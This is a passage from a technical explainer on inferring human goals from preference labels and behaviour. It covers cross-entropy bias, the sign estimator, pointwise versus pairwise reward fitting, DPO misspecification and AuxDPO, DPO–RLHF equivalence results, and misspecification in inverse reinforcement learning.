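The correction makes estimates less precise when some pairs are rare. Suppose 80% of 10,000 comparisons are between A and B, 10% are between A and C, and 10% are between B and C. If outcomes vary about equally for each pair, an equally weighted average over the three pairs is only as precise as one from about 4,200 evenly spread comparisons. Frauen and colleagues warn that very small selection probabilities make such estimators unstable. Their method also assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a pair gets a label is unrelated to what the label would be. They designed it for leaderboards with a fixed list of models, where selection probabilities are easier to determine than for newly generated responses. A pair with no chance of selection cannot be reweighted, so developers have to choose the target weights before collecting the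 data and make sure that every pair with a positive weight can appear.

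## Choose the loss function and what is fitted

Two teams that train on the same preference labels can still recover different goals. They may use different loss functions, which measure how badly a candidate reward function fits the data. They may also differ in what they fit to the labels. One team may fit a separate reward model, as in two-stage RLHF, while the other fits the policy itself, as in DPO.

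### How cross-entropy weights people

The standard loss for comparisons is cross-entropy, and minimising it gives the maximum likelihood fit described earlier. Aouad and colleagues show that when people disagree, this fit recovers a weighted mean of their utilities under certain conditions, with less weight on people who are sure of their choices.

Suppose each response has numerical features φ, such as the activations in a language model's last hidden layer. Person i's utility for a response is θ_i·φ, the sum of its features weighted by θ_i. When comparing two responses, the person picks the first with probability σ(θ_i·x), where x is the first response's features minus the second's. The target is the mean of θ_i over people, because its dot product with φ is the average utility of a response.

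Setting the derivative of the expected cross-entropy to zero gives

E[σ(θ̂·x)·x] = E[σ(θ_i·x)·x],

where θ̂ is the fit and the right-hand side averages over people as well as pairs. Now assume that x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ. Stein's lemma then says that E[g(x)·x] = Σ·E[∇g(x)] for any well-behaved function g. The gradient of σ(θ·x) is σ′(θ·x)·θ, so Σ appears on both sides and cancels:

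E[σ′(θ̂·x)]·θ̂ = mean over people of ω_i·θ_i, with ω_i = E[σ′(θ_i·x)].

The factor in front of θ̂ is positive, so θ̂ points in the same direction as the weighted mean on the right. Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), the weight ω_i is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the person's probability of picking the first response. That product is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure.

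The effect can reverse the sign of the result. For example, responses in the 70/30 population might differ in a single feature, with differences that follow a standard normal distribution. Each unit of the feature is worth +1 to 70% of people and −4 to the other 30%, so the average is −0.5. The weights are about 0.207 for the majority and 0.091 for the minority. The weighted mean is therefore 0.7 × 0.207 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.091 × 4, or about +0.035, and the fit converges to about +0.14. A system trained on it would produce more of a feature that people dislike on average.

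With normally distributed pairs, the users who care most strongly keep some influence, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that the method ignores these users in the limit. A person's weight approaches zero as their preference gets stronger, but their influence, which is the weight multiplied by the strength, levels off at about 0.40. In this example, someone who cares a million times as much as a typical supporter has almost twice the supporter's influence, and caring even more would add practically nothing.

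### Counting choices instead of fitting probabilities

The sign estimator replaces cross-entropy with a classification loss. It chooses the reward function r that maximises

E[ (2y − 1) · sign(r(a) − r(b)) ],

where y is 1 if the person picked a and 0 if they picked b. Each comparison adds 1 if r ranks the chosen response higher and subtracts 1 if it ranks it lower. The size of the gap between the scores makes no difference, so the estimator no longer has to match win rates that no single reward function can produce.

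It recovers the ranking by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every way in which people's utilities can deviate from the average, the opposite deviation is equally common. The proof uses the function

g(t) = E[σ(t + e)],

where t is the difference in average utility between two responses and e is how far a random person's difference deviates from it. If e and −e are equally likely, g(0) = 1/2, because σ(e) and σ(−e) add up to 1. Since g is increasing, a majority prefers the first response exactly when t is positive. Ranking every pair as the majority does therefore minimises the loss, and average utility provides such a ranking.

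Symmetry alone does not ensure that cross-entropy recovers the direction of the users' average weights. In a counterexample from Aouad and colleagues, half the users have weights (2, −1) on two features and half have weights (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0), which gives the second feature no weight. But the first group is surer of its choices and so gets a lower weight ω, about 0.141 compared with 0.207 for the second group. The cross-entropy fit is therefore proportional to (0.141, 0.033), which gives the second feature positive weight and points about 13° away from the average. If the pairs are spread evenly in all directions, the fit ranks about 7% of them wrongly, while the majority ranks them correctly. For a pair that differs by x₁ in the first feature and x₂ in the second, the two groups' utility differences are 2x₁ − x₂ and x₂. These sum to 2x₁, so the majority prefers whichever response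 has more of the first feature.

The symmetry assumption fails in the original 70/30 example. The average value of the new option is −0.5, so supporters deviate from it by +1.5 and opponents by −3.5. Symmetry would require matching groups of equal size at −1.5 and +3.5, and neither group exists. The new option wins 51.7% of its comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it above the default, just as cross-entropy does. The assumption is least plausible when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else, which is also when average utility and majority opinion are most likely to conflict.

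Even without symmetry, if each option can be given any score, the sign estimator chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices, known in social choice theory as the Kemeny rule. This makes the result less sensitive to comparison weights. In Xing's example, a Bradley-Terry fit put B above A even though the majorities were correct. The sign estimator ranks A first for any mix of comparisons that includes every pair. The weights still matter if the majorities form a cycle or the reward model cannot express their ranking.

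The method also has drawbacks. It recovers only the direction of the average weights, so developers have to set the scale of the reward separately. Its proven error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a standard method whose error shrinks with n^(−1/2). The loss is also hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the sign function with the smooth curve 2σ(λz) − 1 and gradually raise λ from 1 to 15 during training. The usual remedy, a convex approximation such as the logistic loss, would essentially bring back cross-entropy and its bias.

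### The digital-twin experiment

To test the estimator, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona's answers and recorded how likely it was to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a utility vector to each persona's probabilities and treated the average of these vectors as the true value.

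Using simulated choices from these vectors, they measured the angle between each estimate and the true average, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means the two are unrelated. They also measured how often the two favoured different answers.

| Spread of personas around the average | Angle, cross-entropy | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, cross-entropy | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
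| As estimated | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 8 times the estimated scale | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times the estimated scale | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The experiment did not force the personas' disagreement to be symmetric, so the improvement does not depend on the assumption holding exactly. The sign estimator also did better than a method that tracked who made each comparison, sorted users into groups and averaged the groups' reward models. That method improved on cross-entropy with two groups but got worse with three or five.

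An angle of 41.6° is still a large error. The experiment also can't show how asymmetric real people's preferences are, because one language model answered for all 200 personas. Language models may role-play minorities with strong views too mildly, which would favour the sign estimator.

Another option is to replace the symmetry assumption with data on response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that a person accumulates evidence and chooses when it reaches a boundary, which tends to happen sooner when the preference is strong. In this model, choices alone don't determine the average preference vector if the boundary is unknown, but choices and response times together do. The method therefore depends on how closely response times follow strength of preference. In the experiment that Xing reanalysed, response times carried little information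 about the size of a difference.

### Ratings one at a time or in pairs

Developers who have numerical ratings can fit them directly or turn them into pairs. In Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, the pointwise method minimises the sum of

[r(x, a) − y(a)]²,

where y(a) is the rating of response a to prompt x. The pairwise method minimises the sum of

[ (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) − (y(a) − y(b)) ]²

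over pairs of responses to the same prompt. If part of the rating depends only on the prompt, the subtraction removes it.

Pointwise and pairwise fitting can converge to opposite goals. Suppose a reward model can use only a response's length and a constant. One prompt has answers of lengths 1 and 2 with ratings of 3 and 2. Another has answers of lengths 5 and 6 with ratings of 9 and 8. The shorter answer is better for both prompts, but the second prompt has longer answers and higher ratings. The pointwise fit assigns each unit of length about +1.35 and so ranks the worse answer higher for both prompts, while the pairwise fit assigns it −1 and ranks the better answer higher. More ratings in the same pattern would not change either result.

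Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the true reward is the sum of a part that the reward model can express and an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt. Their error bound for the pointwise method includes a term for the prompt-only part that does not shrink with more data, but their bound for the pairwise method has no such term. They also construct a case in which the pointwise method keeps choosing bad responses while the pairwise method finds the best ones.

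Pointwise fitting can still be more precise if the reward model can express the whole reward. It learns from differences between prompts, which pairing discards. This helps when the responses to each prompt are nearly alike, because comparing them then provides little information. In simulations without a prompt-only part, the pointwise method did better than the pairwise method in every instance where the data contained any informative pairs. When such pairs were rare, the pairwise method overtook it as the prompt-only part grew.

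Lee and colleagues also trained linear reward models on a small Llama model's answers to 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models as the ratings. On 200 other prompts, they measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best response. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, the pairwise method had significantly lower regret for all three sets of ratings. With 512 responses, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. Few datasets of human feedback have close to 64 ratings per prompt, so these results don't show that pairing helps with typical data.

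The bias in the 70/30 example comes from the bend in the logistic curve, not from pairing. The average difference between honest, comparable ratings of the new option and the default is −0.5, and the estimate from the pairwise squared loss also converges to −0.5. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to the logistic loss.

### How DPO turns a reward into a policy

DPO keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to the policy. As described earlier, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

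π*(a) = π_ref(a)·e^(r(a)/τ) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference policy, τ is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves this equation for the reward:

r(a) = τ·log( π*(a) / π_ref(a) ) + τ·log Z.

Calculating Z would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

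P(a ≻ b) = σ( τ·log( π*(a)/π_ref(a) ) − τ·log( π*(b)/π_ref(b) ) ).

Developers can therefore replace π* with the policy they are training and adjust it to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. The policy defines an implicit reward, τ·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), so the language model also serves as the reward model.

The formula for π* assumes the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. In that case, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO then searches the same set of reward functions as a fully flexible reward model and converges to the same one, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In the 70/30 example, both methods converge to +0.069.

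Real language models don't meet this assumption. They have far fewer parameters than possible responses, so a change that makes one response more likely also affects others. Training only a few layers or a small set of added parameters limits the model further. DPO can therefore reach only the implicit rewards of policies that the model can express. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO projects the true reward onto this set, weighting each pair by how often it appears.

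### A preference reversal with perfect data

The paper's example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is best. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3. The policy has a single adjustable number t and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

e^(t/τ), e^(−t/τ), 1.

Up to a constant, its implicit rewards are (t, −t, 0). It can favour response 1 or response 2, but response 3 always stays between them, so no value of t gives the true order, in which response 3 comes last.

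Suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. They then prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(−1) = 0.269, response 1 to response 3 with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and response 2 to response 3 with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The policy predicts σ(2t), σ(t) and σ(−t) for the same pairs. Let n₁₂, n₁₃ and n₂₃ be the numbers of comparisons. The derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to t is

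2n₁₂·(0.269 − σ(2t)) + n₁₃·(0.731 − σ(t)) − n₂₃·(0.881 − σ(−t)).

At t = 0, every predicted probability is 1/2, so this becomes

−0.462·n₁₂ + 0.231·n₁₃ − 0.381·n₂₃.

The log-likelihood has a single peak, so the best t is positive exactly when its slope at 0 is positive. DPO therefore wrongly favours response 1 whenever

0.231·n₁₃ > 0.462·n₁₂ + 0.381·n₂₃.

This happens once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data, if the other two pairs are equally common. These comparisons correctly favor response 1, but the policy can raise response 1 above response 3 only by pushing response 2 below it.

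Two-stage RLHF behaves differently if its reward model has learned the true rewards. With the same restricted policy, the average true reward is

(e^(t/τ) + 2e^(−t/τ)) / (1 + e^(t/τ) + e^(−t/τ)).

This equals 1 at t = 0 and exceeds 1 exactly when t is negative. A positive t would lower the reward and incur a penalty as well, so two-stage RLHF always moves towards response 2. The following figures extend the example to τ = 1:

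| Procedure | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, ten times as many comparisons of 1 with 3 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| Two-stage RLHF, true rewards and the same restricted policy | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |
| Either method, unrestricted policy | 24% | 67% | 9% | 1.58 |

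In the third row, training on unlimited, perfectly consistent labels makes the policy worse than it was at the start. Even with equal numbers of each pair, DPO and two-stage RLHF converge to different policies, because DPO fits the choice probabilities while RLHF maximizes reward over the policies it can reach. The example proves that a reversal is possible, but it is deliberately tiny and doesn't show how often reversals occur in large models.

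### Adding what the policy cannot express

AuxDPO, the paper's proposed remedy, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the data, which gives the fit freedom that the policy lacks. Without restrictions, these numbers could account for all the choices and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that would not affect a small policy improvement, meaning their average product with the gradient of the policy's log probabilities must be zero.

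In the example, the gradient is proportional to (1, −1, 0), so δ must be the same for responses 1 and 2 but can take any value for response 3. The true rewards then split exactly:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy accounts for the first part, with t = −0.5, and δ accounts for the second. The fit now reproduces every choice probability, so the numbers of comparisons no longer affect the answer. The argument relies on an approximation that is accurate only when the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. With τ = 1, the best restricted policy has t close to −1, so AuxDPO moves t in the right direction but not far enough.

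The researchers tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult exam questions, and RewardBench 2 contains pairs of better and worse responses. They trained the models either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data.

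The researchers also checked the answers that the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote itself on MMLU-Pro. Before training, 25.4% were correct. After training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% were correct with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro questions, 46.6% were correct with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, as one would expect if the policy's limits are the problem. But extra variables can improve training for other reasons, and these benchmarks mostly measure correctness, so the results are only indirect evidence that AuxDPO recovers people's values better.

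### When the two procedures coincide

Published results seem to conflict on whether DPO and two-stage RLHF are equivalent, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the reward model and the policy can each express. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and scores each policy by its true reward minus the penalty.

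| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No, with matching limits | The methods are equally good |
| No | No, with different limits | Either can be better |

The three-response example illustrates most of these cases. If the reward model, like the policy, can express only (t, −t, 0), it makes the same projection as DPO and the policy reproduces the result exactly, so two-stage RLHF makes the same reversal. If only the reward model is limited this way, two-stage RLHF can still favour response 1, while DPO recovers the true order. A separate reward model protects against the reversal only if it can express something that the policy cannot.

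Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the methods coincide when the limits match, first for a simpler penalty that only keeps the policy from becoming too concentrated. Suppose each available reward function is the log probability of some available policy, and let log π̂ be the one that fits the comparisons best. Reward plus the entropy of the policy is then

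E_π[log π̂] + H(π) = −D(π ‖ π̂),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is highest when π = π̂, which is also the policy that a direct fit would choose. The result holds for any dataset, even if the true reward is out of reach. With a reference policy, their proof also requires that the best policies overall are among the available ones. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves another equivalence, for rewards within a fixed range and a constrained range of policies.

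Which case applies depends on how developers build the system. Swamy and colleagues note that reward models usually have the same architecture as the policy and often start from the same trained model. The two models may then have similar limits. Shi and colleagues point to an influential OpenAI system from 2022 whose reward model had 6 billion parameters and whose policy had 175 billion. That difference in size could favour DPO. Training only a few of the policy's parameters against a full-sized reward model could favour two-stage RLHF.

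Online DPO collects new comparisons from the policy as it trains, which changes the weights in the projection. Shi and colleagues show that this can beat both standard methods when the reward model and the policy have the same limits. If only the policy is limited, online DPO may not match two-stage RLHF, even with a sophisticated sampling scheme.

Methods that would converge to the same result with unlimited data can still perform differently on finite data. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n samples, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that looks for a sparse solution can achieve an error of about k·log(d)/n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the second error is roughly a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. Swamy and colleagues suggest that two-stage training often performs better in practice because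 judging an answer can be simpler than writing one, so a good reward model may be easier to learn from limited data than a good policy. If so, more data should narrow the gap between the methods, which it would not do in the three-response example.

### A disputed condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

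log( π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected) ) > −(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) / τ.

They say that otherwise RLHF balances reward against the penalty, while DPO merely tries to improve on the reference policy.

The condition correctly describes when the RLHF policy favours the preferred response, but DPO can match RLHF even when the condition fails. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response a probability of 5% and a bad one 95%, the good response's reward is higher by 1, and τ = 1. The best RLHF policy raises the log odds of the good response by 1, from −2.94 to −1.94, which gives it a probability of about 12.5% and violates the condition. With unlimited data, 73% of people's choices favour the good response. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's log odds exceed the reference policy's by log(0.73/0.27), which is also about 1, so DPO gives the good response the same probability of about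 12.5%.

The argument for a difference between DPO and RLHF assumes that each pair has one fixed winner, but that assumption affects both methods. If people always chose the good response, DPO would keep increasing that response's log odds without limit. A separate reward model trained on the same labels would also keep widening the gap between its scores, and the RLHF policy would follow those scores. In both cases, the labels show no disagreement even though the true reward is finite.

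Yang and colleagues are right that DPO's loss can fall throughout training while the policy still favours the responses that people reject, so a falling loss is weak evidence of alignment. Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints that push the policy to rank responses as people do, and they report better benchmark results. In the example, a policy that met such a constraint would give the good response a higher probability than the bad one. Developers may well want this, but it is a different objective from reward minus the penalty and would lead to a different policy even with unlimited data.

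## Infer goals from what people do

Instead of asking people to compare or rate options, developers can watch what people do and infer their goals with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses for the inferred reward function. Some developers only want to imitate the person, so any reward function that produces similar behaviour will do. Others want to know what the person is trying to achieve, so a reward function that fits the behaviour but gets the goal wrong is a failure.

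### Three models of how people act

Researchers mostly use three behaviour models. Q(s, a) is again the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, but with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step.

The simplest model is optimal choice, in which the person only takes actions with the highest Q. For tasks with several steps, the Boltzmann model described earlier becomes

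P(a in state s) ∝ e^(β·Q(s, a)).

The third model, which Brian Ziebart developed in 2010, is maximum causal entropy. The person maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t · (reward at step t + α · entropy of the choice at step t).

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and α sets its weight. The probability of choosing an action again grows exponentially with the action's value, but that value now includes a bonus for keeping more options open.

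This bonus can change which goal a learner infers. Suppose one door leads to a prize worth 0.5 and another leads to a room with four buttons, each worth 1, and the person can press only one button. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the second door with log odds of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or 62% of the time. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, having four buttons adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the log odds. A learner that assumes this model therefore infers that a button is worth 0.89 less than the prize, because 0.5 − 1.39 = −0.89. A system that maximised the learned reward would always choose the first door, even though its prize is worth less than a button.

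### What a wrong model converges to

Optimal choice is the most brittle of the three models. If a person tries every action at least occasionally, the model implies that every action is optimal, which leaves only reward functions under which all behaviour is equally good. Practical algorithms tolerate some mistakes, and what they learn depends on how they do so.

The Boltzmann model has the opposite problem, because it can explain almost anything. For any person who takes every action at least sometimes, setting

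Q(s, a) = log P(a in state s) / β + a constant for each state

reproduces their behaviour exactly, and some reward function always yields this Q. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person is Boltzmann-rational.

Maximum causal entropy is just as flexible if the reward function can take any form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, with α = 1, the logarithm of each action's probability can serve as its reward. The model's value for each state is then log Σ P(a) = log 1 = 0, so future states add nothing to an action's value, and the predicted choice probabilities equal the observed ones. Other solutions differ from this one only by potential shaping, and a convention such as giving one action a reward of 0 selects one of them. If the behaviour model is wrong, the selected reward function is still well defined,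 but it need not be the person's own, because a bad habit can get a high reward just for being common.

Developers often restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features, θ·φ. Maximum-entropy methods then preserve something useful even if the person doesn't fit the model. For a single choice, the model's probability of option a is e^(θ·φ(a)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The average log-likelihood is

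θ · (person's average features) − log Z.

The derivative of log Z with respect to θ is the model's average features, so at the best fit

model's average features = person's average features.

The same result holds for sequences of actions if features are totaled along the whole path and the fit discounts later steps in the same way. It doesn't depend on how the person actually makes decisions. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the fitted policy earns exactly as much true reward as the person did.

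This guarantee is good for imitation but weak for inferring goals. Suppose a person can have zero, one or two cups of coffee a day and always has exactly one. If the only feature is the number of cups, the fit gives coffee a weight of 0, and the fitted policy serves zero, one and two cups equally often. The average of one cup is right, but the policy doesn't reflect the person's preference for exactly one cup each day. If the person has a second cup one day in ten, the average rises to 1.1 and the weight to about +0.15. A system that then maximises the learned reward without the entropy term serves two cups every day. The feature-matching guarantee doesn't cover that system because it applies only to the fitted policy.

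### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate describe these problems with one equation. Let R* be the person's true reward function and let g be the rule by which the person turns a reward function into behaviour. The learner assumes a different rule, f. With unlimited data, it finds a reward function R that satisfies

f(R) = g(R*).

They call f robust to g if three conditions hold: every solution R is equivalent to R*, f can explain everything g produces, and f would lead to a reward function equivalent to R* if f were correct. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires R and R* to have the same optimal policies. The stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if training doesn't reach the optimum.

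A model that meets these conditions is robust to a person's behavior exactly when that behavior matches what the model would predict for a harmlessly altered version of the person's true reward. For example, a person with β = 2 acts like a person with β = 1 whose rewards are twice as large. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so a learner can get β wrong and still recover the right ranking.

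| Assumed model | Right optimal policies guaranteed if the person | Right ranking of all policies guaranteed if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | fits the model and sometimes takes every best action | (no guarantee) |
| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | acts as the model predicts for some reward function with the same optimal policies | maximises causal entropy with any α |

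The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a person takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 correctly ranks the first action highest, with a reward log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9, above the others. But it assigns the other two equal rewards. If the first action becomes unavailable, the learned reward gives no basis for choosing the action worth 9 over the one worth 0.

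All the guarantees in the table assume that the learner correctly models how the person discounts the future and what the person expects each action to do.

### A wrong discount rate

Suppose a person values a treat now at 1 and an outcome five steps away at 10, and discounts future value by a factor of 0.6 per step. The later outcome is worth 10 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.78, to them now, so they take the treat.

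A learner that assumes a discount of 0.95 and optimal choice infers that the treat is worth at least 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the later outcome, when it is actually worth 10%. If the outcome's value is set to 10, the learned value of the treat is at least 7.7. If the person could have either two treats or the outcome immediately, they would choose the outcome (10 against 2), but a system acting on the learned reward would choose the treats (at least 15.5 against 10).

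Watching the same choice a million times doesn't help, and varying only the delay doesn't help much. The person waits if the outcome is four steps away, since 10 × 0.6⁴ is about 1.3, but not if it is five steps away, so the learner narrows its estimate of the treat to between 7.7 and 8.1. Varying the amount as well is more informative. Offered two treats instead of one, the person waits three steps but not four, which implies a value between 4.1 and 4.3 per treat at the learner's assumed discount of 0.95. No single value fits both ranges, and this shows that something is wrong if the learner can assume that two treats are worth twice as much as one.

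Real people are harder to model because they may not have a constant discount rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a one-day delay matters more when it starts today than when it starts in a month. Owain Evans and colleagues built an approximation of hyperbolic discounting into IRL in 2016.

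### Why even a tiny error can matter

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor removes the guarantee of finding the right optimal policies, if the reward function can take any form and actions affect what happens next. This applies to all three models and to any other model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping.

Their argument moves reward between steps. Suppose a person who discounts by 0.60 can take a direct route worth 0 or a two-step detour. Two possible reward functions for the detour are:

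| Reward function | First step | Second step | Value at 0.60 | Value at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Extreme | +301 | −500 | +1 | −4 |

The person behaves identically under both reward functions, so a learner receives the same data and returns the same answer. But if the learner assumes a discount of 0.61, the two reward functions imply opposite choices, so its answer must be wrong for one of them. Increasing the rewards that cancel can make the error arbitrarily large.

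Wrong assumptions about the environment's dynamics, meaning what each action leads to, have a similar effect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in a grid world. The person acts as though the floor is slippery, so that trying to move right leads straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give +1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1, so the person behaves the same way under either. But if the floor is not slippery, trying to move right earns +1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

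In that paper, Skalse and Abate also measure the size of the error, using a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the learner's discount or dynamics are wrong at all, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the goal, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. For example, a person who very slightly prefers a to b acts almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers b to a, although their goals are opposite.

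### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It measures model error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and those the model predicts under the true reward, and reward error by the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the learned parameters θ̂.

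In any task with continuous actions, for any dataset and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared reward error is more than half its largest possible value. This person is slightly unusual at exactly the actions in the dataset.

In one example, actions lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high actions are better. The constructed person follows the model unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they become a billion times more inclined to choose actions in a tiny window around the one observed action. If the window is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour, but anyone who knew about the quirk would treat the observed action as overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001. A learner that doesn't know about the quirk and sees an action near 1 infers a high θ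 instead.

Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely and exclude them by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of every action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if increasing the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, increasing it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this assumption,

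average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average model error),

where the average on the right is over the states the person visits. A model that predicts behaviour better thus has a lower ceiling on its reward error. Hong and colleagues also bound the model error itself in proportion to the error in the discount or the dynamics.

Experiments in three grid worlds tested how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward. A simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal of unknown value. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, error in the inferred reward rose gradually with error in the model.

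The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged the engine's power, and others had not finished learning the game. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads off to the side. The reward error fell as the researchers gradually changed the learner's model of the player from near-optimal play to this imitation.

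These experiments are encouraging, but their setup favoured the learner. Each task had only one unknown number, so the learner couldn't confuse rewards at different steps. Moving the model directly towards the human policy also guarantees that each change improves the model. A researcher who adds one bias to a model while leaving out another has no such guarantee.

### How far the two results conflict

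We can use the treat example to compare the two results. Suppose the outcome is worth 10, only the treat's value is unknown, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and a discount of 0.6. The person then takes the treat about 56% of the time.

| Discount the learner assumes | Model error | Learned value of the treat (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.61 | 0.0006 | 1.07 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
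| 0.95 | 3.06 | 7.96 |

A small discount error does little harm here, as Hong and colleagues would predict. The squared reward error is about 8 times the model error when the assumed discount is 0.61 or 0.70, and about 16 times when it is 0.95. Their general bound for discount errors is much looser. For an assumed discount of 0.61, it guarantees only that the model error is below about 2.6, which is more than 4,000 times the actual error.

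In the detour example, the discount is also off by only 0.01, but the model error is large. Under the extreme reward function, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the detour 73% of the time, whereas the model predicts 2%, a divergence of about 2.4. Skalse and Abate call this misspecification small because the parameter is nearly right, while Hong and colleagues would call it large because the predictions are badly wrong. Hong and colleagues' bound for discount errors reflects this, since it grows in proportion to the largest possible reward.

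The theorems also cover different sets of reward functions. If any reward function is allowed, potential shaping makes the log probabilities flat in some directions, so strong log-concavity fails and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. They assume that the data determine a unique reward function, which they acknowledge is a lot to assume. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if developers can rule out enough reward functions in advance.

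Researchers still disagree about how to measure reward error. Skalse and Abate point out that two reward functions with tiny values can be very close in squared distance and still encode opposite goals, while multiplying a reward function by 1,000 creates a huge distance without changing the goal. A developer who relies on the hopeful bound therefore needs evidence, which the bound doesn't provide, that the reward has few unknown parameters, that the data determine them, and that the remaining error is too small to change the decisions that matter.

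### Why behaviour can't reveal both goals and biases

A wrong behaviour model is risky, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to learn the right model along with the goal.

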